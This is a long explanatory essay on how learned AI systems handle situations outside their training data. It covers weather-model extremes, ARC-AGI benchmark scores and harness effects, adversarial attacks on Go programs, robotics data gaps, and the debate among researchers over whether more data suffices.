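Learned models may have forecast record heat better than cyclone winds partly because they train on the whole globe, and a local record is often an ordinary value somewhere else. A temperature that has never occurred in London in July is common in Baghdad. Sun and colleagues point out that such models commonly scale each input by its worldwide average and spread, so an event can be unprecedented for a city but still within the range of the model's training data.

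Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a plot of temperature against wind speed. Suppose that all the hottest days in the training data were calm and all the windiest were cool. A hot, windy day would then be a new combination of familiar values, while a day hotter than any in the data would fall outside the range. Their test set consists of values outside the local range, but many of these are probably temperatures that occur at other locations in the training data.

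A network can sometimes handle a new combination by putting together what it has learned about the parts, as image networks partly do with unseen pairings of colour and shape. One such combination is a strong cyclone in an ocean that had only weak ones in the training data. Zhang and colleagues mention another likely example, the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024. GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred in other regions.

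AI weather models can still struggle with new combinations of familiar conditions and with rare storm movements. In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, the training data included very low pressure and tropical seas separately, but no example of the process that joins them. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather predicts typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but does poorly on the few typhoons that turn suddenly.

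When an extreme is stronger than anything of its kind anywhere in the training data, the network has to extrapolate. FourCastNet instead forecast storms that were too weak, closer in strength to those in its training data.

### Substitutes for storms nobody has observed

The simplest remedy is to make rare events count for more in training. The total training error is then

Σ w_i · error_i,

where w_i is the weight of example i. A large weight can help with a storm that appears twice in the data. A storm that never appears has no term in the sum, so no choice of weights can teach the model about it, as Sun and colleagues note.

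Changing how training measures error may do more. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues mathematically that if a network is large enough, how strongly it mutes extremes depends on the error measure and the training data, not on the network's design. The success of Google's ensembles with record heat is consistent with this, since they were trained to represent the range of outcomes and not just the average. However, they also differ from the older models in other ways.

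A developer could also add simulated extremes. Physics-based models can produce storms beyond the historical record, but they seldom do so in ordinary simulations, so finding one takes a lot of computing. Rare-event sampling speeds this up by running many simulations at once, dropping those heading towards ordinary weather, and continuing several slightly different copies of those heading towards extremes. Sun and colleagues propose using a fast learned model to predict which simulations to continue, then adding the resulting extremes to the training data, an approach UC Santa Cruz describes as active learning.

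In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that can calculate how small changes in the starting conditions would alter the outcome. Beginning with Hurricane Fiona of 2022, they adjusted those conditions step by step towards a chosen result. The real Fiona moved north over the Atlantic, but the altered storm followed a track like Hurricane Sandy's and had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal suggest synthetic training data as one use for such storms.

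None of this yet shows that simulated storms can replace real ones. Zhang and colleagues find it promising that FourCastNet made better forecasts after training on strong cyclones, but those cyclones came from ERA5, a reconstruction of real weather. A learned generator may not produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) used one to create a thousand weather sequences leading to the same disaster, and cautions that some may be physically unrealistic. Physics-based simulations are more trustworthy, but a model trained on them could learn their errors, including any tendency to produce record heat too rarely.

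Hybrid models combine physical equations with learned parts. Wessel and colleagues tested one, NeuralGCM, on 2020 temperatures about a mile above the ground. It beat ECMWF's ensemble at most levels of extreme heat, but for records the difference was too small to rule out chance. The test used a coarser grid and an easier variable than their main comparison, so it doesn't show whether the physical equations helped.

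Requiring a learned model to obey a physical law might not be enough either. Near the centre of a cyclone, FourCastNet's winds and pressures violated a basic balance of forces whether or not it had trained on strong storms. The version trained on strong storms could still forecast them, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing training examples mattered more than the violation. For now, Zhang and colleagues recommend running learned and physics-based models side by side, which would at least let forecasters see when the two disagree.

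## Solving puzzles unlike the training examples

Abstract puzzles are an unusually favourable case for adding data, because a program can generate millions of new grid puzzles and check every answer exactly. They are also the case in which apparent brittleness shrank fastest. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles meant to be unlike anything a system had learned from. The best AI systems failed almost completely at it in the spring of 2025, and at its successor, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. By September 2026 they had nearly solved both.

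### A rule for every puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the series in 2019. A puzzle shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. In this invented example, letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

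```
             Input         Output

Example 1    R R . .       B B . .
             R R . B       B B . .

Example 2    G . . .       . . . .
             . . Y Y       . . G G
             . . Y Y       . . G G

Test         . . . P          ?
             O O O .
             O O O .
```

After the first example, a solver might think that red turns blue, or that the rule empties the right-hand column. The second example contains no red and keeps its right-hand column, so both ideas are wrong. In a rule that fits both examples, the block takes the colour of the single cell, which then disappears. The answer to the test is a purple block of six cells with an empty row above it.

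Real puzzles are harder. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into its matching hole.

The designers had several reasons to think that stored examples would not help. Every puzzle has its own rule; Chollet and colleagues compared the candidate puzzles and removed overlaps where one program would probably have solved two of them. Each puzzle comes with only a handful of demonstrations, too few for ordinary statistical learning, and official scoring uses hidden puzzles. The puzzles also require no knowledge beyond basics such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object. Hutter's memorizing learner would score zero on such a test, however many puzzles it had stored.

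For several years the results supported this view. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By early 2024, developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score had risen only to around 34%. However, the first set of puzzles was less resistant than these scores suggested, because the 2020 entries together had solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search.

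### The scores

Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. The table combines scores from its papers with the latest scores from *Results*, its running list of models.

| Date | Test | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 and o3-mini | 3.0% | Model alone |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.0% | Competition entry, $0.20 per puzzle |
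| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | Model alone, $0.81 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | With added software, $31 per puzzle |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | Not stated |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Not stated |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard software |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | Standard software |
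| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard software |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard software |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Developer's own memory management |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The best models' failure rate on ARC-AGI-2 fell from 97% to 7.5% in 14 months. At least two people solved each puzzle in the set, but testers overall solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted, so the best models now do considerably better than a typical member of the public.

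ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions, and has to discover what each control does and what counts as winning. Under the scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, a completed level earns

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a cap slightly above the human level. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, it earns 25%.

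The models scored low in March because they failed to work out the games at all, not just because they played slowly. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level that a model completes earns at least about 4%. Later levels count for more, and the first of five contributes a fifteenth of a game's total. A model that finished only the first level of one game out of 13, as efficiently as a person, would average about 0.5%.

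Newer models did not immediately do better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of them. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2%. The rise took a few months and has several possible causes.

### Practice on generated puzzles

A developer can ask a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones and then solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this loop and notes that it can scale to millions of puzzles. A hidden puzzle would still be new, but it would resemble many that the model had practised on, because the developer had extended the training distribution to cover similar puzzles.

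The clearest evidence that generated puzzles help comes from an open competition. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winning team, NVARC, started from a 2024 entry called ARChitects and made heavy use of generated puzzles. The older entry had scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and NVARC scored 24.0%. The two scores come from different hidden sets of similar difficulty, and NVARC may have made other changes, so generated puzzles may not account for the whole gain.

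The evidence that commercial models have learned from ARC-AGI material is indirect. ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of digits. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each digit stood for. Yet the model's written reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. Someone matching ten colours to ten digits at random would get those two right about once in 90 tries. The model had almost certainly learned from ARC-AGI material.

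This does not show why it scored well. The training puzzles are public, so a model could have picked up the colour code from web pages without anyone preparing it for the test. ARC Prize has also published only one short excerpt, from one model, as evidence. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity with ARC-AGI now helps models on the test, but say they cannot tell whether developers intended this or how much it raises scores.

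For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published only 25 games and deliberately made the 110 hidden ones different, so practising on copies of the public games should be poor preparation. A developer could still train a model on a much wider range of generated games. Anthropic has not explained the jump in Claude Opus 5's score, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which lists targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning as plausible factors.

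### Reasoning and checking

Developers can also train a model to reason at length before it answers, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without this training scored 0%, while reasoning systems scored in the single digits. The difference was small at first, but it was already large on the original puzzles, 76% of which a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved in late 2024 at an estimated $200 per puzzle.

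A version of o3 that cost about $20,000 per puzzle to run solved 88% of the puzzles. A hundredfold increase in spending had halved the failures, with no new training data. But the o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, so this result does not show that reasoning alone was enough.

Extra work helps on grid puzzles because solvers can check their guesses against the examples. A solver who suspects that red turns blue can test that rule on the second example and, if it fails, look for another rule. A program can automate this search by having a model propose a rule, running the rule on the examples and returning any mismatches to the model. The company Poetiq built such a program around Gemini 3 Pro. The search raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% without changing the model, at 38 times the cost.

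Some systems go further and fine-tune their networks on each puzzle's own examples before answering, a technique called test-time training. The leading entries in 2024 relied on it, and the best score on the original hidden puzzles reached 55.5% that year, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). NVARC's method also included it. Test-time training gives the network data from the new situation, but only the few examples that a human solver also gets.

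An extreme version, CompressARC, has no earlier training. Its tiny network starts from random values and trains for about 20 minutes on only the puzzle it has to solve. It solved 20% of an evaluation set of the original puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. A fair number of the older puzzles can therefore be solved without stored examples, given a good way of searching for a simple rule. The newer ones seem to also require knowledge from earlier training.

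### Remembering earlier moves

In a game, a model also has to remember what it has found out, which depends largely on the software used to test it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two test programs. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories, using features the model's developer built for its models.

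OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Its engineers report that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, the oldest moves as well (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When they kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no further training. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

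OpenAI had an interest in the result and ran the test itself, but ARC Prize has since found a large effect on hidden games. The scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
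| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well with its reasoning set to none as at any other setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this score beats Astra's best Standard score by 34 points. Long deliberation before each move therefore cannot be the main reason for its success, although the model may work through some of the problem in its ordinary replies. That might also explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little on the Standard harness, which carries replies forward but deletes private reasoning.

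The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 deletes a model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI trains its models with that reasoning available, so deleting it creates another distribution shift. Some of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 probably reflected this unfamiliar test format more than an inability to learn new games. A person playing the same game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness because the harness treats every company's models alike and because ARC Prize expects a truly general system to cope with those conditions.

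Some software preserves a model's memory and also supplies strategies written by people. In early tests with one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with such a program, the Duke harness. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grid and use the controls, but the people who wrote the strategies had supplied much of the understanding. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer and rules out software made for the benchmark.

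On the same Standard harness, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September, so most of that gain probably came from the model's training or design rather than from memory. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it was not trying moves at random. But its best run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

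### Experiments with known training data

Outsiders cannot tell how new a puzzle was to a commercial model, because the model's training data is secret. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by training a model themselves. Zhao and colleagues did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) to study chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, trained small language models in it from scratch, and tested them on problems that differed from the training examples in a controlled way.

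Zhao and colleagues tested models on problems that differed from the training examples in task, length or format. To give an invented example, a model that has learned to reverse words and to shift letters along the alphabet might have to do both, handle longer words than any in training, or solve the same problem in a different layout. Zhao and colleagues found that the models' reasoning, which they call a "brittle mirage", broke down as the problems moved away from the training distribution. The researchers' explanation is that a model reproduces the kinds of reasoning in its training data, so the steps can look sensible without forming a method that works on other problems.

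It is doubtful how far the DataAlchemy results apply to large models, because a small network trained only on one artificial world has very little to carry over to a new problem. Broad pretraining can change that completely, as it did for Lin and colleagues' pouring robot. The experiment is good evidence that fluent reasoning can coexist with brittleness, but it cannot establish how brittle a system like Astra is.

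*Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested existing models on a more practical problem, recovering a formula from data. For example, given measurements of charge, field and force, the system should return the law F = qE. The models had trained on large collections of randomly generated formulas, with values calculated over a limited range of numbers. Like generated puzzles, this data is exact and easy to produce in any quantity.

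The researchers used 144 known formulas, mostly from physics, and gave each system 255 data points per formula. The points came from the whole range of numbers used in training, from a smaller part of it, or from outside it. The best pretrained model recovered 31% of the formulas when the points came from the whole range. It did markedly worse with points from the smaller part, and worse still with points from outside the range. PySR, a program that searches for each formula from scratch, recovered slightly more than 45% and was fairly consistent across all three conditions.

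The models' low scores have other causes too. One model had trained only on formulas with up to two variables, while the test included formulas with as many as ten. But that does not explain the decline across ranges, because the formulas were the same in every range. Only the numbers differed, not the laws connecting them, so this is a covariate shift.

Even for the formula y = x², multiplying the inputs by a constant or adding a constant to them usually stopped the pretrained models from finding it, and a little noise in the outputs stopped nearly all of them. Two models tolerated considerable changes in how the points were spread over the range, and one still worked after rescaling in one direction. Voigt and colleagues did not run PySR on this test, so the evidence for its advantage comes from the 144 formulas.

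Adding search to a pretrained model did not fully solve the problem. TPSR, a hybrid that searches for formulas with guidance from one of the pretrained models, was very accurate within the training range but also became less accurate outside it. Checking can reject wrong formulas, but the search will still fail if the model never guides it to the right one. The same could happen with a grid puzzle whose rule is unlike any the model tends to propose.

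Voigt and colleagues conclude from experiments with their own model that larger or more varied training sets are unlikely to solve the problem. The models they tested are small and specialised, and most date from 2021 to 2023. A current general-purpose model could instead write a search program like PySR. The model and program together would be more robust, even if the model remained poor at recognising formulas by itself.

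### First scores and later scores

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A year of progress on one kind of puzzle evidently did not carry over to the other under the official conditions. The missing memory was part of the reason, but with memory the model still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Smaller models show a similar pattern. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

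A high score on hidden puzzles shows that a model can solve new examples of a known type, which takes more than memorization and is enough for many purposes. It is much weaker evidence that the model can solve the next unfamiliar type, because the developers may have spent the intervening months bringing the test into the training distribution. A rising score on the same test could result from that work or from models getting better at learning new things in general, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Astra's efficiency on games deliberately unlike the public ones is some evidence of general improvement.

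A test that appears after the model is finished can come closer to measuring how it handles unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and the model could have read a great deal about the original. A fairer trial would use a new type of problem, fix the model and its software beforehand, and count only the first score.

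The speed of improvement is also a poor guide to how quickly other systems will become less brittle. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a computer can run them thousands of times without breaking anything. A developer who wants a robot to fold unfamiliar laundry has no comparable way to generate new items or check whether the robot folded them correctly. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

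## The dispute over whether more data will be enough

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that more data makes learned systems less brittle. They disagree about how much less brittle these systems can become and what resources that will take. Some researchers belong to more than one camp. Supporters of scale often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, because it argues that general methods with ever more computing power beat methods built on human expertise. But Sutton is also a prominent critic of how companies train their models today.

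### Broad data and familiar parts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that systems generalize once their training is broad enough. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compares two early language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2. He recalls that GPT-1 trained on perhaps a billion words of literary text, and that getting better at that text did little for its performance on other kinds. GPT-2 trained on a much wider range, web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and its skill began to carry over to other kinds of text. Amodei also remembers giving a model a list of houses with their sizes and prices. It continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, although he says it had never seen that exact task.

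Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going the same way. Developers began with mathematics competitions, then added programming, and are now adding many other tasks. They can't cover every skill a user might want, but he expects that training on a wide enough range of tasks will let models handle tasks outside it.

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes a similar case for robots in an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). He says generalization becomes compositional once it reaches a certain level, meaning a system combines familiar parts in new ways. For instance, a language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, though people use that alphabet almost entirely for single words in dictionaries. His company's laundry robot once picked up two T-shirts by mistake. When the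 second got in the way of folding the first, the robot threw it back in the bin, and it did the same whenever someone dropped an extra item on the table. It also stood a shopping bag upright after the bag tipped over, though nobody had asked the operators to collect data for that.

Levine expects working robots to gather much of the remaining data, in what he calls a flywheel. A robot that does one job well enough for real customers collects experience, which improves it and prepares it for other jobs. On Automated, a robotics podcast, he says he ultimately wants robots collecting data in many different settings. Mistakes at home usually do little harm and are easy to see. A badly folded T-shirt is obvious and the robot can try again, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. People can also coach the robot. Once π0.5 was good enough, its developers improved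 it further by telling it in words what to pick up next. In September 2025, Levine's median estimate was that a robot could run a household by itself in five years.

These examples may be less impressive than they look, because the training data may already have included similar cases. GPT-2 may have done better on other kinds of text because its web training data contained them, so the tests were no longer out-of-distribution. CLIP's skill with drawings depended heavily on having seen drawings in training. Levine himself is sure that somebody picked up a fallen shopping bag during data collection. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, mostly accepts Amodei's claim about generalization but adds that models do worse out of distribution.

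Which explanation is right matters a great deal for rare cases, because data can't cover cases it has no examples of, but it hardly matters for a robot that meets only slight variations on familiar things. Levine says that nobody yet knows how much robot data will be enough, or which kinds of extra data will make a robot fast, robust and good with rare cases. A large data flywheel doesn't guarantee those qualities, since Waymo's was collecting about two million miles a week when its cars were driving past school buses.

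### Go programs that generate their own games

The board game Go is a cleaner test of what unlimited data can do. A program can play against itself for as long as its developers can pay for computing time, and the rules determine exactly who won. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, learned this way and plays far better than any person.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it did not play Go well. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacking program let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training.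 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the method and beat KataGo without computer help.

KataGo's training games came from strong players much like itself, which presumably had little reason to try such a plan. Another million games of that kind would probably add few examples of it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training data, but a newly trained attacker beat that version in 91% of games. The researchers then trained KataGo and its attackers in turn for several rounds, each against the other's latest version, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. They also replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design, a vision transformer, which lost 78% of games. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but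 most of the effective new attacks were variations on the ring.

This is strong evidence against the idea that unlimited data is enough by itself, since Go has fixed rules and perfect scoring. Amodei's claim is more modest because he asks for breadth as well as quantity, and games between near-copies of one player are narrow. However, the repeated rounds of attack and defence were meant to add breadth, and KataGo still didn't learn in general that an opponent can capture a ring.

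On the other hand, the attackers played game after game in search of a weakness. A robot working in a kitchen usually has no opponent doing that, and an ordinary player who didn't know about the ring would almost certainly lose to KataGo. The result is most worrying for systems that people have a reason to attack, such as fraud detectors. For accidental failures, it shows that a serious weakness can remain after an enormous amount of practice, but not how often anyone would run into it.

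### The price of each further nine

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he recalls taking a flawless demonstration ride in a Waymo car in about 2014 and thinking the technology was very close. He explains the long wait that followed as a "march of nines". Reliability of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. He says each further nine takes about the same amount of work, and he thinks Tesla got through two or three during his five years there.

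If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, the work needed to prevent each failure grows tenfold with each nine. In 100,000 attempts, going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents 9,000 failures, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents 900.

The amount of data needed can rise even faster. If the error falls as one over the square root of the amount of data, as in one of Hutter's examples, each further nine takes 100 times as much data as the one before, and three take a million times as much. For each nine to take the same amount of work, the work of obtaining each example would have to fall about 100-fold every time, or engineers would have to find better ways of choosing and using data. Growing fleets and better methods have partly achieved this in driving. But Karpathy's rule is an impression from experience, and he doesn't offer measurements to support it.

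Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, is more concerned with how to get the data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot recordings at the time contained about one year of data.

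He sees problems with each obvious way to close the gap. Steering robots by remote control is slow. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but handling objects depends on tiny changes in contact and friction. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

Goldberg would therefore combine learning with conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning, so that robots can start useful work sooner and collect data as they work. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of robot data. They drop a package a few times an hour, and people deal with it. If the recordings cover all of that sorting, the machines handled about 500 packages an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of roughly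 99.4%. That rate is evidently high enough to run a business when a failure only means a dropped package.

Despite these concerns, Goldberg agrees with Sutton that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He disputes the timetable. The Robot Report contrasts his view with those of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Tesla and Nvidia, who expect humanoid butlers and factory workers within a few years.

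The best reply to Goldberg is that data is already being collected faster. Figure's phone app has been collecting more than 40,000 hours of video a day, or over four and a half years' worth. At that rate, 100,000 years of video would take no more than about 60 years to collect. The videos lack robot motor commands, so Goldberg's objection about precision still applies, but pretraining on them considerably raised Helix 2.5's success in unfamiliar homes. Robots may also need less data than language models. Levine says Physical Intelligence's data was only one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets used for text and image models, though he doubts that such counts mean much, since successive moments in a robot recording are nearly identical.

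### A measured price in document search

In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) measured what robustness requires in search, where data is far easier to collect. Their models turn a query and each document into lists of numbers, then rank the documents by how well their lists match the query's. The researchers trained the models on between 30,000 and 480,000 pairs of web queries and matching passages, then tested the English ones, without further training, on 18 other collections covering nine kinds of search task.

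Error on these unfamiliar collections fell as a power law in the amount of training data, down to a floor. Extra data improved results more on unfamiliar collections than on familiar ones, while larger models mainly helped with familiar ones. In the ImageNet experiments, by contrast, random fractions of the dataset all gave the same effective robustness. One possible reason for the difference, which Liu and colleagues also suggest, is that a larger sample of web searches includes more varied examples.

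They also tested documents that an attacker had altered by swapping important words for synonyms, so that the documents would rank higher than they should. Here the error fluctuated too much to fit a power law, until the researchers included altered documents in training. After that, it followed

error ≈ (2,810 / n)^0.80 + 0.07,

where n is the number of training pairs. By this formula, the error falls from about 0.22 with 30,000 pairs to about 0.09 with 480,000. Most of what remains is the floor of 0.07, so more data of the same kind would do little. Liu and colleagues suspect that floors like this may come partly from wrong or missing labels, in which case some of the remaining error isn't the model's fault.

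One estimate is that making the best model of the time 10% better on both familiar and unfamiliar searches would require ten times as much training data and a model about 25 times as large. This extrapolates well beyond the experiments behind it, in which the data varied only 16-fold and the models were much smaller. The data could become cheaper, since queries written by a language model worked nearly as well as human-labelled ones.

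### What data might leave out

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, believes current language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He also asked why it needs enormous numbers of demonstrations, or massive simulation, before it can act at all.

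His answer is that machines need a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, as Brown University (2026) reports. If s is the current state of the world and a is an action, the model f predicts the next state:

s′ = f(s, a).

To plan, the system tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A robot built this way needs no demonstration of a particular task if f correctly predicts the results of its actions.

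LeCun doesn't dispute the need for data. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he compares a large language model with a four-year-old child. A person would need half a million years to read the model's training text, but the child has taken in a comparable amount of data through vision alone in about 16,000 waking hours. So LeCun's complaint is partly that text is the wrong kind of data.

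Levine points out that video is harder to learn from than text. Text leaves out most of what people don't care about, but a camera pointed out of a window records clouds, cars and pedestrians, and a system could spend all its capacity on predicting the clouds. LeCun's designs try to avoid this by predicting an abstract summary of the scene instead of every pixel.

V-JEPA 2, a world model from LeCun's time at Meta, shows some of this approach's promise. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the robot version needed less than 62 hours of robot video to pick up and place objects zero-shot with robot arms in two laboratories. But V-JEPA 2 had first trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and picking and placing is one of the easier robot tasks.

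The strongest objection is that a learned world model can be brittle too. FourCastNet is in effect a world model of the atmosphere, although it doesn't model actions, and it badly underestimated storms when researchers removed strong cyclones from its training data. A robot that plans with a faulty prediction will choose the wrong movement.

Some of LeCun's examples are also becoming outdated. He told a Paris conference in 2026 that there were no domestic robots and no Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Since then, a robot from the company Sunday has folded laundry in 20 homes, using a model that learned from recorded chores. He is still right about Level 5 cars, and no robot has learned a new skill as broad as driving in 20 hours.

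Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalize well within the range of their training examples and poorly beyond it. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers. It was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0. A person who saw 0110 copied as 0110 and 1010 as 1010 would also copy 1111 correctly, but the network produced 1110. Its last output had never had to be 1 in training, and learning to copy the other digits didn't affect how it handled the last one, so more even numbers wouldn't have helped. Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit rules and variables alongside learning.

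A network can pass this test if its designers make all the outputs share the same connections. Modern language models share connections across positions in a text and copy unfamiliar strings easily. The failure therefore came from a particular design, and the remedy was to change that design, which supports Marcus's point that data alone doesn't determine what a network learns. Developers have partly adopted his proposal by letting models write and run programs, so that a model can leave exact copying or counting to ordinary code.

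Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that robot developers are recording the wrong thing. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he predicts that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous despite the large sums spent on training them. According to Fortune (2025), he argues that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, and video records none of what they sense. A person tightening a jar lid and a person resting a hand on it can look the same on camera. If two actions look the same but require different forces, no number of videos can teach a robot which force to use. The worn fingertip described earlier poses the same problem.

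The reply is that developers can collect touch data if they need it. Sunday's chore gloves already contain sensors, though far fewer than 17,000. Many chores may also need less touch than Brooks supposes. When Patel visited Physical Intelligence and turned a pair of shorts inside out, a robot with two-fingered grippers turned them the right way round and folded them. But cloth doesn't break when a robot squeezes it too hard. Scientific American contrasts Brooks's prediction that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use with Huang's view in March 2025 that this was "a few-years-away" problem.

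### Learning on the job

Some critics think the main weakness is that training ends before a system is put to use. A new employee who meets an unfamiliar machine learns how to use it, but a trained network normally stays fixed until its developer updates it. Sutton wants systems that learn continually from the results of their own actions. Patel's paraphrase of the objection, in the interview with Amodei, is that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser, so companies may be scaling the wrong thing.

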